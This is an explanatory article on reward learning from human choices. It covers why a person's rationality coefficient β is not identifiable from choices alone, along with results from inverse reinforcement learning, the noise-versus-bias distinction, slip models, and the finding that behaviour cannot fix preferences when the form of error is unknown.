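# Can a learner estimate how rational each human is without circularity?

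## What a rationality coefficient is and why estimating it seems circular

Reward learning is a part of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, such as which of two chatbot answers they prefer, how they show a robot to carry a cup across a room, or whether they reach for the off switch. The system treats each choice as evidence about a reward, which is a number for how much the person values an outcome. (Economists and psychologists often call this "utility".) People make mistakes, and some make more than others, so the system must also assume or estimate how closely a person's choices follow that person's rewards. This is usually expressed as a single number, the rationality coefficient, written β.

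The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping large language models after their initial training. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict the comparisons, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function, but from observed behaviour, usually demonstrations of a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a comparison as a choice between two options and a demonstration as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have taken, so one formula for choice can describe both.

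### The choice rule

That formula is the Boltzmann choice rule: the chance that a person chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. With only two options, x and y, it becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(x) − R(y))))

where R(x) − R(y) is the utility gap, the difference in reward between the two. The rule looks simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other. The log-odds equal β times the utility gap.

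At β = 0, the person chooses between the two options at random, however large the utility gap between them. When the gap is 1, a person with a β of 1 chooses the better option 73% of the time, a person with a β of 2 does so 88% of the time, and a person with a β of 5 more than 99% of the time. The gap matters just as much as β. Someone with a β of 1 does barely better than chance when the gap is 0.1 but chooses the better option 98% of the time when the gap is 4. So β is a slope that describes how fast errors become rarer as the gap grows, not an error rate.

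The Boltzmann rule has a long history in psychology and economics, sketched in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In one derivation, a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks whichever looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, within some slack of the best, and as little as possible about anything else. More slack means a lower β. Neither derivation shows that people really choose this way, and much of the rule's appeal to engineers is that it is easy to compute with.

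### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between x and y many times. Ann picks x 88% of the time and Bob 73%, so their log-odds of picking x are about 2 and 1. Any rationality coefficient and difference in value between x and y that multiply to 2 will account for Ann's choices, and any that multiply to 1 will account for Bob's.

| Explanation | Ann's β | Ann's utility gap | Bob's β | Bob's utility gap |
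|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is twice as careful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann cares twice as much | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann cares four times as much, and Bob is the careful one | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three rows predict the same choices, but a system should act differently depending on which row is correct. If Ann is more careful, the system should trust her answers more than Bob's on other questions. If she cares more, and there is only one x to give away, she has the better claim to it.

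A million more choices between x and y would give the 88% and the 73% more precisely, but would not change the table. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the model. Here the product of β and the utility gap is identifiable, but the two factors are not. Adding other options does not remove the problem, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. As is usual, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, settle this scale ambiguity by convention, rescaling the rewards to a standard size and letting the β values adjust. Conventions differ between papers. Kaufmann and colleagues let β run from 0 to infinity, while Shejole and colleagues confine it to the range from −1 to 1, with −1 for a worker who reverses the true ranking. A β of 1 is therefore the maximum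 on Shejole and colleagues' scale, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues' scale has no maximum.

Ann and Bob have counterparts in depression research. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed 392 sessions of a task in which people judged whether a mouth, flashed for a tenth of a second on a cartoon face, was long or short. Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other. When unsure, healthy people typically come to favour the answer that is rewarded more often, but people with anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure that marks depression, do so less. The paper attributed this mainly to lower sensitivity to reward. But its choice rule had no separate noise parameter, so a general weakening of the link between reward and choice would also have been counted as lower sensitivity.

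Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, cite the same result as evidence of a higher "temperature" (the inverse of β), meaning that the patients choose more randomly. They explain that both readings are possible because value and temperature are "two sides of the same coin". A clinician cannot determine from these choices alone whether a patient values rewards less or chooses more randomly.

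### The circle

A learner can't count a person's errors without knowing which option the person values more, and by how much, and it can't infer those values from the person's choices without already knowing how often the choices are wrong. Bob picked y 27% of the time. Those picks were errors if he prefers x, but the only evidence for that preference is his choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem more generally. They use the term "planner" for the process, including all its errors and biases, that turns a person's reward into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner. They point out that even a learner that needs only the reward must know something about the planner to infer it.

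The Boltzmann rule is a very restricted planner that represents all human error with a single parameter, β. If the rule holds and β is positive, the learner can infer from Bob's 73% that he values x above y, but not by how much. If the planner could be anything, Bob's behaviour would fit any reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove. How much of the circularity is real therefore depends on how much the learner may assume about the form of human error.

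### Why learners want a β for each person

The scale ambiguity matters mainly when a system pools feedback from many people. A system that served one person could set β to 1, measure reward in whatever unit resulted, and still rank that person's options correctly as long as the choice rule held.

Shejole and colleagues note that crowdworkers vary in knowledge and effort, and that some click through as fast as they can for the pay. Agreement rates give a rough sense of how much labellers vary. In an early language-model project that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, researchers picking among four options agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They agreed with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. A later team kept in close touch with its labellers. On a different task, its researchers agreed with the labellers 77% of the time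 and with one another 73% of the time. These figures don't distinguish carelessness from differences in taste.

Standard practice ignores the spread. The usual reward-model formula, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the two-option rule above without β, which amounts to setting β to 1 for everybody. Liu and colleagues warn that treating all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism can bias the learned reward, since annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *PEBS* (2026) attributes the problem to the pooled objective, which drops the index that records who gave each answer, so differences between raters get mixed up with reward. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that common training methods treat a three-to-two vote exactly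 like a unanimous one.

If the first row of the table is true, Ann and Bob share a utility gap of 1 and differ only in care. When equal numbers of their answers are pooled, x wins about 80% of the time, so a system that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1.4. Adding a third annotator who clicks at random lowers the share for x to 70% and the inferred gap to about 0.9, though nothing about x or y has changed. If the random clicker labelled only some of the pairs, only those pairs would look closer than they are, and the system would get the relative sizes of its rewards wrong.

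With a β for each person, the learner could ignore the random clicker and weigh the others' answers properly. If Ann and Bob are equally likely at the outset to favour either option, one answer from Ann shifts the odds by a factor of about 7 and one from Bob by a factor of about 3, so two answers from Bob cancel one opposing answer from Ann. The learner could also decide whom to ask next, which matters when annotation is expensive.

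Some methods, such as the one in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), give each person a separate β but assume the values are already known. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) describes this assumption as typical of the field and sometimes unrealistic. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that there is still no practical way to estimate β. Even a good estimate may not generalize, because Liu and colleagues observe that the same annotator can be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

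### Noisy, biased, inconsistent

People who call an annotator "unreliable" may mean any of three things, and β measures only one of them.

β is meant to capture noise, the random scatter in a person's choices around what they value. Noise favours no particular kind of option, affects choices less as the utility gap between options grows, and averages out over enough repeated choices.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people who judge language models tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help. Adding more annotators who share this bias does not remove it. A system that uses the Boltzmann rule treats the bias as a preference and infers that people value assertiveness. A strong bias can even raise the estimated β, because it makes choices more consistent.

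Consistency is whether a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A learner can check this without knowing anyone's reward, so it is tempting to use consistency in place of the other two. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured it in PRISM, a dataset in which people score language models' replies out of 100. They found pairs of closely similar prompts and replies scored by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs. Across all annotators' pairs combined, the share was 20%, which suggests that annotators with many such pairs were more consistent. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

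Such figures don't translate directly into β values, because a careful person facing two nearly equal options will flip between them and look inconsistent only because the gap is small. Consistency can also mislead, and that error is easier to miss. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developers meant emotionally supportive, can pass every repeat test and still answer a different question from the one the developers asked. Inconsistency can also be skewed in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, out of 100, a shift that a single noise parameter cannot represent.

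### What the learner holds fixed

Even if noise were the only problem, Ann's 88% and Bob's 73% would have more than one explanation. Ann has twice Bob's β if the two share the same rewards, but she cares twice as much if they share the same β. A learner can also fix the reward by experiment. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which people receive a known reward function and give feedback as if it were their own, so that β is the only unknown left. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which the noise varies from one response to another. It proves that preference pairs alone cannot separate the size of the rewards from the size of the noise, but that they can if the learner also has, for each response, the probability that its utility exceeds each of two set thresholds. Whether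 a learner can estimate how rational each person is depends on what it holds fixed, and it cannot determine what to hold fixed from the choices alone.

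## What choices reveal when the form of human error is known

Suppose the Boltzmann rule is exactly right, each person's β is positive and constant, and the learner can repeat every question any number of times. The log-odds of each choice equal β times the utility gap, so the learner can measure each of a person's gaps multiplied by the same unknown β, which cancels out of the ratio of any two gaps. If Ann picks x over y 88% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, her log-odds are about 2 and 1. The gap between x and y is then about twice the gap between y and z, whatever her β is. The learner can also check the rule, which predicts that Ann's log-odds for x over z are about 3, meaning she picks x about 95% of the time.

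Ann's mistakes make this possible. If she never erred, she would pick x over y and y over z every time, which would reveal the order of the three options but not the distances between them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that comparisons between courses of action leave fewer candidate rewards with Boltzmann noise than without any noise. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on unlimited data. With many other kinds of noise, the frequency of mistakes would not reveal the distances.

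### Why the scale stays open

The one thing the learner can't get from all this is the unknown number itself. Take any β and reward function R that fit a person's choices, and any positive number c. Replace β with β/c and R with cR. The log-odds of choosing x over y become

(β/c) × (cR(x) − cR(y)) = β × (R(x) − R(y))

which is what they were before. The same holds with more than two options, because β and R enter the Boltzmann rule only as a product. (Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either, but that ambiguity is harmless, since choices depend only on gaps.)

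It would be natural to hope that richer behaviour could settle the matter. People plan ahead, and a choice today changes what they can choose tomorrow. The standard model of such tasks, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics (the chance that each action leads to each next state) and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. A policy gives the chance of each action in each state. The person now chooses between actions according to their action values, Q, which count the immediate reward and everything that follows:

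Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. If we multiply every reward by a positive constant c, the old action values multiplied by c solve the new equation, because c factors out of the maximum. The equation has only one solution, so these are the new action values. Dividing β by c cancels the scaling, so the policy stays the same.

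A second common model, maximum causal entropy, gives the person a bonus for keeping their choices random, weighted by 1/β. The maximum in the equation becomes (1/β) × log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′)). Replacing β with β/c and Q with cQ again multiplies this expression by c, so the conclusion is the same.

Neither argument depends on a particular γ or particular dynamics, so the scale ambiguity remains even if the learner watches the same person at home and at work, or under long and short deadlines. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for agents who never err: multiplying the reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. They compare choosing the scale to choosing between dollars and cents.

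### What stays open even when β is known

If the learner knows β, it can work out the differences in reward between options in a one-off choice by dividing the log-odds by β. In sequential tasks, knowing β is not enough, because the learner can infer only the combined value of immediate reward and later consequences, not how much each contributes.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out this problem for agents who act optimally. They characterised all the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal and found a great many, which they called "degeneracy". When rewards depend only on the state, the condition is a list of linear inequalities requiring the agent's action in each state to be worth at least as much as each alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these inequalities. Ng and Russell chose among the possible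 rewards with a heuristic that picks the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but this does not show that the chosen reward is the right one.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers the reward's scale, any constant added to it, and the all-zero reward, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards lead to the same behavior in one environment but would lead to different behavior in another. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about another square, y, and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent then heads for y, the learner knows that y has value and roughly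 how that value compares with x's.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can set any dynamics can completely remove experimental unidentifiability. The learner first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent values a state the same as a 70% chance of the best state and a 30% chance of the worst, that state gets a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The theorem assumes that the agent never errs, that the reward isn't constant, and that the learner sees the agent's whole policy in each environment.

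Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand set-ups gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on average for the reward of at least one square. Using several mazes is worthwhile even when none of them is ideal.

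Skalse and colleagues show that a noisy agent's Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to exactly two kinds of change when β, the environment and the discount factor are known.

Potential shaping is one way to change the reward without changing how courses of action compare. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s′) subtracted at the next, because discounting multiplies the later term by γ. Over a whole course of action, only the Φ subtracted for the starting state remains, and no decision can affect that.

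The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average reward the same. If a fair coin always decides whether Ann gets outcome h or outcome t, a learner can't tell from her choices whether the rewards are 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. The same result holds for the maximum causal entropy model. Scaling is missing from the list only because the theorem takes β as given, so a learner who doesn't know β has to add scaling to the list.

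### A second environment or discount rate

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show by counting why one environment is never enough to determine the rewards. They let rewards depend on the state and the action, but not on the outcome, so redistribution doesn't arise. With n states and k actions, the learner must find n × k rewards. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The learner is therefore short by one number per state. Cao and colleagues prove that the missing numbers are the values of the states. For any values the learner assumes, exactly one reward function matches them and produces the observed policy.

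Changing how much the future counts can supply the missing information. Suppose Ann has a β of 1 and is deciding whether to go to the dentist, which is unpleasant today, brings a benefit tomorrow, and has no effect after that. She goes 69% of the time (log-odds of 0.8) when her discount factor is 0.9, and half the time (log-odds of 0) when it is 0.5. Today's reward plus 0.9 times tomorrow's is therefore 0.8, and today's plus 0.5 times tomorrow's is 0. The only solution is −1 for today and 2 for tomorrow.

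Cao and colleagues' theorem covers two observed policies that serve the same reward under different discount factors or different dynamics. The reward is unique up to an added constant if the two settings are "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of potential shaping. Identification fails if one non-trivial potential in the first setting and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one. For example, no change of discount factor would help if all the actions in each state led to the same place. Cao and colleagues also warn that settings that barely meet the condition give unstable answers, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities then cause large errors in the reward.

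This theorem leaves only a constant open because Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows λ, which is 1/β and sets the scale of the rewards. Without that assumption, choices don't determine the scale. In the dentist example, a β of 0.5 with rewards of −2 and 4 predicts the same 69% and 50%. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with Amin and Singh's, which leaves the scale open.

Economists often use a different fix, which is to treat the reward of one "anchor" action in each state as known, usually zero. *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for the software package econirl, gives a proof that every other reward follows if the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor are also known and people sometimes take the anchor action. The anchor supplies the one number per state that Cao and colleagues found missing. It doesn't determine β, because the same steps work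 for any β and yield a different reward each time. According to the page, choices can't prove an anchor right. A wrong anchor still fits all the observed behaviour, and the mistake shows only when conditions change and the predictions fail.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Probabilities can be used to measure how much a person cares about different outcomes, as in Amin and Singh's gambles, and everyday decisions often involve them already. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions by someone who doesn't know the right answer, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who starts treating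 at 20% behaves as if a missed heart attack were four times as bad as a needless treatment.

The learner only has to find the probability of a heart attack at which the doctor's decision switches. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to estimate c within ε with a chance of error of at most δ, where p measures how often cases near the threshold come up. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough, because any sane doctor treats patients who are certainly having heart attacks and sends home those who are certainly healthy, whatever c is.

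This theorem assumes that the doctor makes the best use of all the information, but Laidlaw and Russell relax that assumption. The doctor might instead apply the best rule that uses only blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which information the doctor ignores, it needs essentially the same number of decisions as before. If it knows only a list of possibilities, it can still recover c under a further smoothness condition, but the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Knowing only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones is not enough to determine c, even with unlimited data, because the learner has to know the form of the error.

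The method also assumes that the learner knows the true probabilities and that the doctor weighs outcomes by them. Either assumption may fail in a real hospital, and people often violate the second. Even when all the assumptions hold, the learner recovers only the ratio between two harms. Doubling both harms leaves every decision the same, and β doesn't appear in the model, because Laidlaw and Russell's doctor makes no random errors. Decisions under uncertainty are a good way to learn how someone weighs one outcome against another, but they don't show how intensely the person cares.

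### Fixing β with a range or a prior

Something from outside the choices has to set the scale. The simplest way is to normalise the range of values. If the learner assigns 0 to a person's worst option and 1 to their best, then β equals the log-odds of choosing the best over the worst. This is only a choice of unit for one person, but using it to compare people assumes that the difference in value between the worst and best options is the same for everyone.

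The answer also depends on which options are on the list, even if the people stay the same. With only x and y, Ann's log-odds of 2 and Bob's of 1 become βs of 2 and 1, so Ann looks twice as careful. If we add an option z that both dislike, and each picks x over z with log-odds of 6, both βs become 6. Ann and Bob then look equally careful, and Ann seems to care twice as much as Bob about the difference between x and y.

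A prior is the other common choice, and its influence is harder to see. Suppose Ann answers many questions, and the standard deviation of her log-odds across them is 2. The learner's prior gives utility gaps a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Log-odds are β times the gap, so the learner estimates β by dividing the standard deviation from Ann's answers by the one from the prior, which gives 2/1 = 2. If the prior had given the gaps a standard deviation of 0.5, the same answers would have produced an estimate of 4.

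In most statistical problems, more data reduces the influence of the prior, but that does not happen with a prior of this kind. With 100 unrelated questions, normally distributed gaps and no strong initial view about β, the learner would report a β of about 2, give or take 0.14. With 10,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.014. These margins reflect uncertainty about the spread of Ann's log-odds, but the learner takes the spread of her utility gaps as given. If that spread is really 0.5, the learner has become very sure of a value that is half the true β. Anyone who reports a β from such a model should also report how it changes when the prior's spread is doubled or halved.

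### Slips

Some errors do not depend on the utility gap. People press the wrong key, misread which answer is on the left, or stop paying attention for a moment. A simple model adds a slip rate ε, the probability that the person picks at random instead of following the Boltzmann rule. With two options, the chance of picking the better one is (1 − ε) times the Boltzmann probability, plus ε/2.

| Utility gap | Picks the better option (β = 1, no slips) | Picks the better option (β = 1, 10% slips) |
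|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Slips hardly affect accuracy when the options are close in value. When the gap is large, Boltzmann errors almost disappear but slips persist, so accuracy levels off at 95%.

The scale ambiguity doesn't affect the slip rate, because changing the unit of reward doesn't move the ceiling that slips put on how often a person picks the better option. A learner can therefore measure this part of a person's unreliability from choices alone, provided that the slip model is right and some of the reward gaps are large. Suppose Ann picks x over y 95% of the time, and y over z 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule alone, she should pick x over z 99.7% of the time. If she still picks x only 95% of the time, and other long chains of comparisons also level off at 95%, a slip rate of 10% explains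 it.

A learner whose model leaves out slips has to treat the 5% of odd answers to easy questions as ordinary noise, so it underestimates either Ann's β or the size of the large gaps. How common slips are depends on the work. Laidlaw and Russell would not expect a doctor to leave obvious heart attacks untreated at random, but a tired crowdworker may well slip on the three-hundredth comparison of the day.

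### When the scale matters

A system that only has to find one person's best option can ignore the scale, even if the options are gambles, because doubling every reward doubles every expected reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for sequential tasks by analyzing how wrong a learner's model of human error can be before the learned reward misleads. If the learner assumes the wrong β, the learned reward still ranks every policy correctly in the environment where it was learned. This holds even if the true β varies with the reward in any way. But they prove that a wrong β is the only mistake a learner using the Boltzmann model can make and still be sure of getting the whole ranking right.

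When only the best policy matters, the noisy model tolerates much more misspecification. The person only has to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. By contrast, Skalse and Abate find no misspecification that a learner can tolerate if it assumes people never err. This difference is a good argument for using a noisy model even when nobody knows the right β.

The guarantee does not hold if the discount factor or dynamics are wrong, or if the learned reward is used in a new environment. In the earlier example of a fair coin, Ann's choices fit rewards of 5 and 5 for the two outcomes, but they also fit 1,000,005 and −999,995. If the coin's odds change even slightly, the two versions lead to very different behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward can then be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows, however small the change. Their result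 requires that rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, which Cao and colleagues rule out. For anyone who plans to reuse a learned reward elsewhere, this sensitivity to small changes is a much more pressing concern than β.

The scale of the learned reward starts to matter when the reward is compared with or added to a quantity that has its own unit, most obviously another person's reward. Suppose Ann prefers project x with log-odds of 2, Bob prefers project y with log-odds of 1.5, and the system adds up their utilities. If both have a β of 1, x wins by 2 to 1.5. If Ann's β is 2 and Bob's is still 1, the utility difference between the projects is only 1 for Ann, and y wins. Pooling their answers about a shared reward takes less information, since the ratio of Ann's β to Bob's is enough to weight the answers.

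The same problem can arise within one person who gives several kinds of feedback. Ann may compare menus on a screen and demonstrate driving routes in a car. If her log-odds of choosing the better option are 2 in both tasks, a learner that uses one β for both concludes that she values the two improvements equally. But demonstrating a route is harder than clicking on a menu. If her β for demonstrations is half her β for comparisons, she values the improvement in route twice as much as the improvement in menu. Asking her to compare a few of the same routes on the screen would determine the ratio of the two βs, because the difference in value between two routes is the same in both tasks. Without such comparisons, the learner can only assume the ratio.

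Whether a robot should defer to a person also depends on β. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to Ann and a 20% chance of being worth −1. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6. The robot could instead ask Ann, who knows the plan's value but answers with Boltzmann noise, and drop the plan, for a value of 0, if she says no. If her β is 2, she answers correctly 88% of the time and asking is worth 0.68, so the robot should ask. If her β is 1, she answers correctly 73% of the time and asking is worth 0.53, so the robot should go ahead without asking. The size of β matters here because the robot didn't get the values 1 and −1 from Ann's choices. If it had inferred them from her choices, using the same assumed β throughout, any error in β would cancel out of its prediction of how often she is right.

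Fixed penalties work the same way. A delivery robot may weigh Ann's convenience against the cost of electricity, and a developer who fine-tunes a language model usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. The developer can correct for this by adjusting the penalty's weight until the results look right, but this only fixes an error in the overall scale of the rewards, not errors that vary between annotators or topics.

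### Why a noisier annotator can be more useful

A learner that does know each person's β can use it to decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* explains why the most rational person isn't always the best choice. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational annotator always picks A, so the learner never finds out that the difference is slight. An annotator who sometimes picks B shows that the two are close.

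By a standard measure, Fisher information, one answer carries β² × p × (1 − p) units of information about the size of the gap, where p is the chance of picking the better option. When the gap is 1, an answer carries about 0.20 units from an annotator with a β of 1, 0.44 from one with a β of 2.4, and 0.17 from one with a β of 5. The β of 2.4 gives the most information possible for this gap, and an annotator with that β is wrong about 8% of the time. With a β of 10, the figure falls below 0.005 because the annotator almost never makes the mistakes that the learner needs to estimate the gap.

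In the paper, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated restaurant recommender. It had to learn how much people care about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness by asking 21 simulated users, whose βs ran from 0 to 4, to compare pairs of restaurants. Over 100 questions, a learner that picked the user whose answer it expected to be most informative did better than one that always asked the most rational user or one that asked users at random. It began with the high-β users, whose answers quickly show which of two restaurants is better, and moved to users with lower βs once it needed to know how much better.

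The finding depends on the learner knowing every β, each β staying constant, and all the users sharing one reward. When β is unknown, an occasional choice of B may mean that the gap is small or that the annotator is careless, which is the ambiguity the learner started with. If the learner overestimates β, it treats careless answers as precise evidence that the gap is small. If it doesn't know even the form of the errors, it has no formula for inferring the size of a gap from mistakes.

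## Why no amount of behaviour suffices when the form of error is unknown

The Boltzmann rule lets a learner infer the relative sizes of Ann's utility gaps from how often she makes mistakes. If the learner drops the rule and allows that people may err in any way, it can't even tell which of two options Ann prefers, however long it watches her. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, and then argue that favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy when many theories fit the same data, doesn't help.

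### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as they can by assuming that the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows Ann's whole policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Watching her any longer would therefore teach the learner nothing.

Formally, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π if

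p(R) = π

A decomposition of Ann's behaviour is a reward R and a way of planning p such that someone who had R and planned by p would do exactly what Ann does. The learner is looking for the R in the right decomposition.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. Ann's behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that don't return π for any reward function.

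Amin and Singh could remove experimental unidentifiability by watching an error-free agent in new environments. That remedy fails here, because Ann's policy already covers every situation.

Suppose Ann eats a slice of cake whenever someone offers her one, and afterwards says she wishes she hadn't. Most people would conclude that she cares about her health and gives in to temptation. We can represent what she cares about with a reward function R, which is 1 for refusing the cake, 0.5 for admitting regret (which makes the next slice easier to refuse) and 0 for eating the cake or keeping quiet. But at least five different pairs of a reward function and a decision procedure fit what Ann does and says.

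| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to eat cake and to say she regrets it, and makes no mistakes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do neither, and always does the worst thing available |
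| Sensible: eats cake when offered it, otherwise pursues the reward | R | She wants to be healthy, and eating the cake is her mistake |
| Sensible planner, negated | −R | She wants to ruin her health, and admitting regret is her mistake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Negating a planner means reversing the sign of the reward before the planner uses it, so −p(R) = p(−R). If the reward is also negated, the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R). The last two rows therefore always predict the same behaviour, but a robot that acted on the fourth row would hide the cake, and one that acted on the fifth would bring more.

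The likelihood of Ann's behaviour under a given reward is an average over planners, weighted by how probable each planner is. The learner can't compute this average until someone supplies the weights. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be without a further premise.

### Ordinary noise can do the same

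Even noise that averages out to zero can explain any choices if the learner knows nothing else about its form, so the theorem does not depend on bizarre planners, such as one that always picks the worst action.

Economists ran into this problem with quantal response equilibrium, a model of games in which players make noisy choices and correctly anticipate how noisy the other players are. Researchers tested it in laboratory games, where they set the payoffs themselves, and it often fitted the results very well. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without strong restrictions on the errors, the model can fit any pattern of play in a single game, so a good fit is uninformative. The proof also covers one person choosing alone.

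For example, suppose x is worth 1 more than y to Bob, yet he picks y 90% of the time. Perhaps he overrates y by 1.5 nine times out of ten and underrates it by 13.5 the tenth time. His errors then average zero, and he picks y 90% of the time because he always picks whichever option looks better at that moment.

In Haile and colleagues' theorem, the model can fit any choices even if the errors on different options must be independent, or must all have the same distribution. Most applications assume both, which does limit what the model can fit. With two options, for instance, the better one must then win at least half the time. Haile and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier result by the economist Steven Berry, who took the distribution of the errors as given and showed that exactly one set of average utilities matches any given choice probabilities. Choices therefore reveal the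 utilities if the form of the noise is known. Haile and colleagues instead take the utilities as given and show that some form of noise will account for any choices.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept that the theory needs restrictions on the errors to make testable predictions. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tested one such prediction in a series of related games and rejected it for the pooled data, but could not reject it for more than half of the individual players. Players who err in different ways could produce this result, but each player also supplies less data than the pool, which makes rejection harder.

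Reward learning from comparisons has the same weakness. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies a model in which the log-odds of a choice equal attention times the utility gap, plus a default, which is a pull towards one option regardless of its value. Attention corresponds to β but may differ between pairs of options. Ann chooses x over y 88% of the time, which means log-odds of about 2. If she prefers y by 1 and her attention is 1, a default of 3 in favour of x gives the same 88%. The paper proves that any set of rewards can fit any comparison data in this way, and that a larger reward model, a prior over rewards or more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

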